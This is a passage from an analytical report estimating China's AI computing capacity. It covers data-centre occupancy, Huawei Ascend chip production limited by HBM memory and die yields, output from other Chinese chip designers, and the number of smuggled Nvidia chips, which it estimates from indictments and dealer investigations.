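At a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, the estimate depends on how quickly the operator, VNET, fills its buildings. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* allows three months to install equipment after a building is structurally complete, which gives 123,000 H100e by December 2025. Sean (2026), in *GDS Q3 2026*, reports that Chinese data halls take 12 months to fill, and that VNET had 330 MW not yet in use. If the Ulanqab buildings filled evenly over 12 months, they would have held only about 56,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The two assumptions would give the same total by late 2026 if customers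 took all the space. Epoch names ByteDance as the likely tenant but marks this as speculative. At Malaysian sites, too, the tenant is often harder to identify than the size of the building.

### Idle and nominal clusters

Chinese companies and local governments rushed to buy AI chips in 2023 and 2024, and many announced clusters of 10,000 GPUs. Some of these were clusters only in name. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites An Lin of Alibaba Cloud, who divides the announced clusters into "fake", "pseudo" and "true" ones.

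| Type | Where the chips are | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | Spread over several data centres, with a few hundred or thousand in each | A list may count one large cluster that does not exist, while satellite surveys probably miss the small sites |
| Pseudo | In one data centre, but split between different models | The chip count can be right, but the largest possible training run is smaller than it suggests |
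| True | In one data centre, linked closely enough to train a single model | Both can be right |

Pilz and colleagues excluded 36 systems worldwide that were not clearly single clusters, which would remove some of the fake ones. A pseudo cluster is harder to detect from outside, and it may also be fairly cheap to fix, since Pilz and colleagues put better networking at 10% to 20% of a system's total cost. Satellite surveys help little with either type, because 10,000 H100s need only about 15 MW and Epoch says it can miss sites below 100 MW.

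Larger sites can have finished buildings with many empty racks. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) describes a new hall in western China, designed for 100,000 Chinese chips, with less than 20% of its racks filled. The hall could look complete in a satellite image. An estimate that applied the 76% from Horinger would be almost four times too high.

Empty racks make an estimate of chips owned too high, but chips that are installed and idle do not. Reports of low "utilisation" often don't distinguish the two. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five meanings of the word, including the share of racks filled, the load on running chips and the share of capacity that earns money. It cites one centre where fewer than half of the racks were filled and the servers in them were less than 30% used, so the centre used under 15% of its planned capacity.

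National figures for chip use are also incomplete. Huxiu cites CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, which found that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025, or 37%. A card-hour is one chip running for one hour, so about 434,000 chips could supply 3.8 billion card-hours in a year. By then, China had legally imported almost 2 million AI chips and had made others itself, so the 37% figure probably leaves out most of the chips that large technology companies run for themselves. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost none of the chips in its cloud servers are idle, although he was speaking to investors.

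A Tencent Cloud manager put average utilization at under 30%, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). He multiplied 0.6 for how fast the chips run by 0.5 for how fully loaded they are. By his figures, only about half of the capacity is idle. The rest of the shortfall comes from chips running below their rated speed, which is normal even in a busy cluster. DeepSeek's V3 training run, for example, averaged about 17% of its chips' peak 8-bit speed.

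The most widely quoted figure, that up to 80% of China's new AI computing capacity was idle, is probably too high for the country as a whole. It comes from local media reports, which TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats from *MIT Technology Review*. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) map more than 1,000 Chinese data centres totalling over 24 GW and reject the view that they are mostly empty. One technology company leases about a fifth of the national capacity. However, a lease does not prove that the racks are full, and the 24 GW includes ordinary data centres as well as AI ones.

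The unused chips are also often the less useful ones. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports a shortage of advanced chips alongside idle lower-end ones, and attributes the idleness partly to incompatible software and poor scheduling. A Chinese developer can therefore be short of compute while a data centre elsewhere in the country has idle chips.

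## Models of Chinese chip production

Researchers can also estimate China's supply of AI chips from what its factories could have produced, without knowing who bought the chips or where they are. Most of these models cover Huawei, whose Ascend chips provide most of China's domestically produced AI computing power. The models count dies (the pieces of processed silicon that do the arithmetic) and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the two parts that are hardest to get.

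### The scarcer part sets the total

Each finished chip needs a fixed number of dies and HBM stacks, so the part that runs out first limits production:

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The packaging yield is the share of chips that still work after the factory has joined the dies and the memory in one package.

Erich Grunewald, whose forecast of H200 imports now looks much too high, used this method for Huawei's 2026 production. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies and eight HBM stacks. With a packaging yield of 70%, the calculation is:

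- Dies: 9.4 million ÷ 2 = 4.7 million chips, or 3.3 million after packaging losses.
- HBM, high case: 7 million stacks ÷ 8 × 70% ≈ 610,000 chips.
- HBM, low case: 2 million stacks ÷ 8 × 70% = 175,000 chips.

HBM is the limit in both cases. More dies would add nothing, while each extra million stacks would add 87,500 chips.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce 2 million stacks in 2026, the same as the low case. They thought this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But each 910C needs eight stacks, so 2 million would make at most 250,000, and only if none were lost in packaging. Grunewald's estimate of 175,000 from the same supply is probably better.

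### Die size and yield

The die count depends on how many dies on each silicon wafer are free of defects. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies drops exponentially as the dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI's example is a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table uses this rate for the dies in the 910C and its successor, the Ascend 950, and does not account for the space lost at the edge of a wafer.

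| | 910C die | 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | about 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 106 | 177 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 19 | 62 |

SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's dies, does not publish its yields, so they could be better or worse than estimated. But even at a yield of 18%, HBM would still limit production. Grunewald's high case needs about 1.75 million good dies, or roughly 8,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026.

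The table also helps explain why the 950 is slower than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier Ascend dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve the yield. The 950 has 40% less die area than the 910C but is only about a third slower, so its performance per unit of die area is no worse. At the yields above, a wafer of 950 dies would provide over twice the computing power of a wafer of 910C dies. This favours Epoch's explanation, although Huawei would have had less reason to shrink the die if its foundry had good yields.

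### TSMC dies and Korean memory

Much of Huawei's output to date contains foreign parts. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the United States tightened its controls in 2020. A teardown is strong evidence about the chips examined, but it does not show what share of all 910Cs contain the same parts.

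Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, in violation of US export controls. Huawei obtained them through an intermediary called Sophgo, and Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after one of the dies was found in a Huawei product.

These dies could account for almost all the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have required about 2.8 million at a packaging yield of 70%. SMIC also made Ascend dies in both years, but one cannot infer how many from the shipment totals alone.

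Huawei's memory came mostly from a stockpile. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks that China had acquired from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and when they took effect.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
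2. It had used them in about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. That comes to 6.1 million stacks in working chips.
3. At a packaging yield of 80%, those chips consumed 7.6 million stacks, which leaves 2.8 million.
4. Each further 910C uses up ten stacks after losses, so the remainder is enough for 280,000 chips.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 chips. A packaging yield of 70%, as in Grunewald's calculation, would have almost exactly the same effect.

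### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million chips that year, equal to 880,000 H100e. The table gives Epoch's and Grunewald's figures in H100e, counting a 910C as about 0.77 and either version of the 950 as about 0.51.

| Model and memory source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, 2 million HBM stacks | 175,000 910Cs | 134,000 |
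| Grunewald, 7 million HBM stacks | 610,000 910Cs | 470,000 |
| Epoch AI, total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| – memory other than HBM | 750,000 950PRs | 379,000 |
| – stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 910Cs | 330,000 |
| – Chinese HBM | 240,000 950DTs | 121,000 |
| – smuggled HBM | 80,000 950DTs | 40,000 |

(The four parts add up to slightly less than 880,000 because of rounding.)

Grunewald's central forecast for Chinese compute from all sources was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with about a quarter from Huawei's domestic production. That quarter is about 200,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, or 300,000 by the measure in US export rules. Epoch's estimate is therefore roughly three to four times as high.

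The two models give similar estimates for chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch's 240,000 such chips equal 121,000 H100e, and Grunewald's low case equals 134,000 H100e. Most of the gap between the models' totals comes from foreign memory and the 950PR, which isn't subject to the HBM limit.

The 950PR is a version of the Ascend 950 designed for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but can use relatively slow memory. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in quantity. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM. It also runs at half the speed of the 910C's memory. Huawei describes the memory as HBM of its own design, but Downing (2026) notes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei has not named the manufacturer. If the memory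 were true HBM, Huawei would have to split its scarcest component between the 950PR and its other chips, and a total of 1.5 million would be much harder to reach.

The 750,000 figure is Huawei's production target, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI uses it without an independent count. Epoch notes that its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch's total also comes from Huawei's plans.

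The target of 750,000 950PRs is puzzlingly low. Without HBM as a limit, Huawei should be able to make as many 950PRs as it has dies for. At a packaging yield of 80%, 750,000 chips need fewer than 2 million dies, about a fifth of the 9.4 million in Grunewald's model. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that production would probably fall short of demand. Good dies may be much scarcer than the models assume, packaging may be the limit, or the timing of production may explain the low target. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, so almost every chip completed in 2026 would have begun production by the end of April, just as DeepSeek's V4 model was increasing demand.

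Epoch AI estimates the supply of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied restricted memory to China. It counts revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled HBM and divides it by a price of $15 per gigabyte. The resulting 2025 flow is enough for 150,000 910Cs, in addition to the 280,000 from the stockpile, and the 2026 flow is enough for 80,000 950DTs, the version of the 950 with faster memory. Epoch calls this part of its estimate "highly speculative". Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had already closed, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal. If smuggled HBM cost $45 per gigabyte instead, the same revenue would pay for a third as much memory, and Epoch's total would fall by about 100,000 H100e.

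### From memory wafers to chips

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, used CXMT's listing documents to estimate its HBM capacity. CXMT earned about 99% of its 2025 revenue from ordinary memory, so HBM contributed at most about 1%. They estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and project that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

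The 30,000 HBM wafers a month is a rate for the end of 2026, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip. If the rate rises steadily, the chips finished in 2026 use at most about 110,000 wafers, far fewer than the 360,000 that a full year at that rate would give. Epoch finds that accounting for the gradual increase and the delay cuts its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by about three quarters.

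Even that may be too high. At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. Two months later, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited unnamed people who said only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin by the end of the year. Downing reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

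Very few chips finished in 2026 would contain memory from production that starts in November or December. If the 950DT depends on that memory, most of the 240,000 chips that Epoch assigns to Chinese HBM will probably arrive in 2027. Removing all of them would reduce Epoch's 2026 total by 14%, to about 760,000 H100e. The effect on later years could be larger, because Chinese HBM has to replace a foreign stockpile that Epoch expects to run out in 2026.

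### How earlier forecasts compare

Forecasts of Huawei's output have varied widely, partly because some sources count dies and others count finished chips. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across its range. Gulf News' reprint of the Bloomberg story, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, also gives a target of 100,000 for a new chip with four dies. The two chip targets add up to 700,000 chips, which would contain exactly 1.6 million dies.

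| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | H100e in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | no forecast | no forecast |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 190,000 to 230,000 |
| Huawei's reported plan, September 2025 | not given | 700,000 | at least 460,000 |
| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | about 640,000 |
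| McGuire's high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | about 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He also says that SemiAnalysis, their research firm, expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That range is close to the firm's forecast for 2026, so he may have attached it to the wrong year. Epoch's later estimate for 2025 agrees with Patel and colleagues and with McGuire's high case.

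Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 unless it could smuggle more HBM, whereas Epoch expects the number of chips to almost double. Patel and colleagues had considered that Huawei might switch to slower memory, but dismissed this because such chips would be unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then planned half of its output around such a chip, the 950PR. Excluding the 950PR, Epoch estimates production of about 490,000 H100e in 2026, slightly less than its estimate of 530,000 for 2025. Patel and colleagues were therefore right that HBM would limit Huawei's production, but they underestimated how far Huawei could design around the shortage.

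The unit also overstates the 950PR's usefulness, since a 950PR counts for as many H100e as a 950DT even though its memory is less than half as fast. The 950DT would be far more useful for generating long answers, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

### Evidence from Huawei's sales

Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Spread over 1.5 million chips, the 2026 revenue is $8,000 per chip, half the $16,000 reported for both the 910B and the 950DT. At $16,000 per chip, Huawei would sell 750,000 chips in 2026 and about 470,000 in 2025, well below Epoch's estimates for both years. These counts may be too low because Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres, the 950PR is probably cheaper since it doesn't use HBM, and the forecast relied on orders from early in the year.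 Still, the revenue figures are a reason to doubt the highest production estimates.

Huawei's statements about deployment give a lower limit on 910C production. In September 2026 it announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", systems that link many chips to work as one, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each contains the standard 384 chips, they hold at least 384,000 910Cs. That fits the estimate of 653,000 for 2025, since Huawei also sells 910Cs in smaller systems. It is harder to reconcile with the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000, unless customers deployed many of the supernodes in 2026.

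ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster of 950DTs began operating in mid-November 2026 and cost about $150 million. At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, it can contain at most 7,500 chips. Huawei had therefore started to deliver the 950DT, but such a small first cluster so late in the year makes Epoch's estimate of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 look optimistic.

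Huawei has also claimed that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, said this in the autumn, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim does little to help choose between the forecasts, because Nvidia's legal sales in China were so small in 2026 that the claim could be true even if Huawei made only 175,000 chips.

Huawei is also ahead of schedule with its next chip, the Ascend 960, which TechNode reports is due in early 2027. A system of 4,096 of them has 1 million gigabytes of HBM, or about 244 gigabytes per chip. Each 960 has two and a half times as much HBM as the smaller version of the 950DT but is only roughly twice as fast. As long as HBM supply limits production, moving production from that 950DT to the 960 would slightly reduce the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes.

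### Other Chinese chip designers

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese designers had supplied chips totaling about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 0.56 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
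| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

The nine smaller designers together sold almost as many chips as Huawei, about 1.2 million, but these provided only 23% of the computing power.

ChinaTalk considers these figures more reliable than its estimates of smuggled or rented chips, because company reports support them. Listing documents could improve them by showing revenue and shipments more clearly. But the figures for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around the middle of 2025, while others run later, so the total is probably a little low for any date near the end of 2025. The total also leaves out some small companies, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, because ChinaTalk could not find their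 chips' specifications.

Much of the range comes from how chips are converted to H100e. ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 910B has 34% of the H100's speed, while Blablová and Rahman put it at 38%. The gap between rated and actual performance may be larger. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 77% on paper. Changing only the 910C's figure to 60% would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 795,000 H100e.

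Many of the smaller designers also need HBM, so their future output is tied to Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but only 65% in 2028, as companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba expand. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar have already raised their prices by 20% to 50%, and Reuters links the increases to the cost of memory. A national forecast that added up each company's production plans could count the same HBM more than once.

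## Indictments and grey-market reports of smuggled chips

Outsiders estimate the number of smuggled chips from criminal charges, press investigations and interviews with dealers in China. Epoch AI's estimate, the fullest, was published in April 2026 and puts the total at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers only finished chips that physically reached China, so it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

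Epoch estimates this total in two ways. The diversion estimate is based on chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain outside China, and its median is 530,000 H100e. The resale estimate is based on dealers selling the chips inside China and has a median of 700,000 H100e. The two should roughly agree, since nearly every smuggled chip should be both diverted and resold.

### Cases of alleged diversion

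For the diversion route, Epoch lists 12 cases from 2024 and 2025. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Press reports of a gap between imports and inventory |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | Criminal case in Singapore |
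| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Eight smaller cases | about 17,000 | about 17,000 | Indictments and press reports |
| Epoch's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power, and neither has led to a conviction at trial. The plea deal is much stronger evidence, but it covers only about 1% of the chips.

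The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, an employee and a broker, but not the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for Chinese customers. The only amount it specifies as sent to China is at least $510 million of servers, allegedly shipped between late April and mid-May 2025. At Epoch's average dollars per H100e for the case, that is about 29,000 H100e, or a fifth of the figure in the table.

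Epoch has some reason to count more than this, because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the servers, reportedly bought by a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 MW of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred. This makes it unlikely that OBON was running all of them itself, but it does not show where they went.

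Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked, it could find only about 86,000 of them. Epoch counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, though they could also have been in warehouses that Nvidia had not visited.

Epoch discounts both cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then reduces the total further because some reports may be false or exaggerated, with a median accuracy of 80% and a range from 61% to 94%. With the middle of each range, the calculation is roughly:

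- Supermicro: 141,000 × 75% ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 50% ≈ 55,500
- Other cases: about 30,000
- Total after the discount for accuracy: 191,500 × 80% ≈ 153,000 H100e

Only a little over half of the 282,000 H100e is left after these discounts.

### What share of smuggling comes to light

The next step allows for smuggling that nobody has reported:

smuggled compute = discounted cases ÷ detection rate

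The detection rate is the share of successful smuggling that journalists or officials eventually uncover. It affects the result more than any other input.

| Detection rate | H100e, from 282,000 before discounts | H100e, from 153,000 after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch's median rate is about 25%. The 612,000 in the table is higher than Epoch's median of 530,000 because the table uses the midpoint of each range, while Epoch runs a Monte Carlo calculation.

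The evidence for the 25% detection rate is thin. Epoch bases it partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to learn how much they miss, and nobody has done the same for buyers of AI chips.

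The study also gives two different ranges, a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The footnote's median of 24.5% is the midpoint of 10% and 60% on a logarithmic scale, which is weak evidence that the model used the narrower range. The choice of range mostly affects the low end of the estimate, as the last two rows of the table show.

Epoch says it is "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, but its diversion model supports less confidence. If the model's results follow a lognormal distribution, the published median and interval imply roughly a one in five chance of a total below 300,000. The combined estimate gives a much lower probability, but only because of the evidence from dealers.

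### Dealers in China

Epoch estimates sales through the resale route by multiplying the number of dealers by the sales of each. This basic method and most of the inputs for 2024 come from Grunewald and Fist's calculation, described earlier.

The evidence comes largely from two newspaper investigations in 2024. *The Wall Street Journal* identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. Many sellers had dozens of chips a month. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell banned chips and spoke to 11 of them. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

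A dealer that sells dozens of chips a month sells perhaps 300 to 1,200 a year, while the middle of Epoch's range for each dealer is about 1,600. The higher figure is defensible because a few dealers sell far more than the rest. But dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and if one dealer sells to another, this method may count the same chip twice.

Epoch makes three changes to the earlier method. The first is to model dealers' sales with two random factors, one for the whole market and another for each dealer. Giving every dealer the same randomly drawn sales figure makes the range of totals unrealistically wide, while drawing a separate figure for each dealer makes it too narrow, because high and low sellers largely cancel out.

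The second change allows for chips that buyers import without a dealer. Epoch assumes that dealers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a range of 57% to 96%. Dividing by 82% raises the total by about a fifth.

The third change concerns 2025, when newspapers published fewer counts of dealers. Epoch widens its range for the number of dealers to 20–200 and allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States restricted the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, which Epoch converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One company, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million. At the same average price, that is 9,600 chips in about three months, or roughly 38,000 a year, close to Epoch's upper limit of 40,000.

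If one dealer can account for 40% of reported sales, the number of dealers is a poor guide to the size of the market. An investigation that missed one such dealer would leave out more chips than dozens of small shops sell combined.

The resale estimate has a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e, slightly wider in relative terms than the diversion estimate's interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It also provides a rough check on the detection rate. If the true total is 700,000, the 153,000 H100e in discounted cases is 22% of it, very close to Epoch's assumption. But the rate would be 67% at the low end of the interval and 7% at the high end, so the check rules out very little.

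### Combining the two routes

Epoch combines the two routes by repeatedly drawing one random result from each and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion. The combined interval is narrower than either original because a very high result from one route is usually averaged with a more ordinary result from the other. The narrower interval is justified only if the two routes tend to be wrong for different reasons.

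The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that each route follows a lognormal distribution with Epoch's published median and interval, and it gives diversion 60% of the weight. Epoch does not state its weights, but this weighting closely reproduces its result.

| Errors in the two routes | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.5 million |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | about 630,000 | 240,000 to 1.7 million |
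| Fully shared | about 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |

Epoch's interval therefore seems to assume that the errors are unrelated. The largest errors may well be unrelated, because a wrong detection rate would distort only the diversion route and a wrong figure for sales per dealer would distort only the resale route.

However, the routes share some evidence. Five cases appear in both of Epoch's lists, though they total only about 9,200 H100e. A larger overlap probably involves Supermicro. The $510 million of servers in the indictment allegedly went to China during the months that the *Financial Times* investigated, and the newspaper named Supermicro repeatedly. Epoch says it can't tell how many chips are in both accounts. Both estimates are also too high if smugglers moved fewer Blackwell chips than Epoch thinks.

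The middle row of the table is probably closest to the truth. It lowers the median by only about 5%, but the bottom of the interval drops from 290,000 to 240,000, below the sum of the public allegations.

Averaging also assumes that both routes should count in every case. If one route is roughly right and the other is badly wrong, it would be better to choose between them at random, using the same weights, than to average them. That gives a range of about 190,000 to 1.9 million, almost the same as if the errors were fully shared.

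### Why similar estimates are weak confirmation

Two earlier estimates are fairly close to Epoch's. One, by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers 2024, and the other, by ChinaTalk, covers 2025. The table gives the medians and 90% intervals that Epoch calculated for its comparison.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
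| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |

The later estimates build on the first one, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar model for 2025. Epoch's resale method uses the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and sales per dealer. All three rely on much of the same journalism, and the Supermicro indictment affects both estimates for 2025. If the CNAS range for sales per dealer is wrong, all three estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

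CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. The range is so wide that smuggling could be trivial or one of China's main sources of compute. CNAS describes the estimate as an extrapolation from known cases and warns against reading it as a sum of confirmed ones.

Much of the difference in H100e comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch assumes that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and CNAS about 67%, with slower A100s making up most of the rest. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The change in mix also explains most of the growth in Epoch's figures. The number of chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their combined computing power tripled.

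ChinaTalk estimates the total for both years at 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This total counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e. With the chip mix CNAS assumed, those chips would equal about 103,000 H100e, and the total would be about 415,000.

ChinaTalk's range for 2025 is also surprisingly narrow, given that reporters published less about dealers that year. Its upper end is about three times its lower end, compared with a factor of 45 for CNAS's estimate of the number of chips.

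The Supermicro case shows how sensitive these models are to a single news story. After the indictment, ChinaTalk raised its lower limit on smuggling to account for the case, and its median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. An estimate of total smuggling should already include undiscovered schemes, so discovering one should raise the detection rate, and the total need not change much. Some increase is reasonable if the case was larger than the model had allowed for.

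Epoch's diversion route has a similar problem. If a new case adds 10,000 H100e to the list after discounts and the detection rate is still assumed to be 25%, the estimated total rises by 40,000. Each discovery would add three times its own size in undetected smuggling to the estimate, even if investigators were only getting better at finding smuggled chips.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed since April

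Epoch treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because reports named other companies as Megaspeed's suppliers. Prosecutors have since connected them. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), released on 8 December, alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that this seems to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. The charges do not accuse Nvidia of involvement.

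In the new indictment, prosecutors allege that a Japanese front company bought more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed, some with Blackwell chips (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). If each server held eight chips, that is at least 8,000 chips, or 8,000 H100e if nearly all were H100s and 20,000 H100e if all were Blackwells.

It is unclear whether these servers should be added to the total. They may already be among Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips if they went through Malaysia, but Epoch's list omits them if they went to China by another route. They are probably not part of the $2.5 billion in the first indictment, since a different company bought them. The connection between the two cases therefore does not so far suggest that Epoch counted many chips twice.

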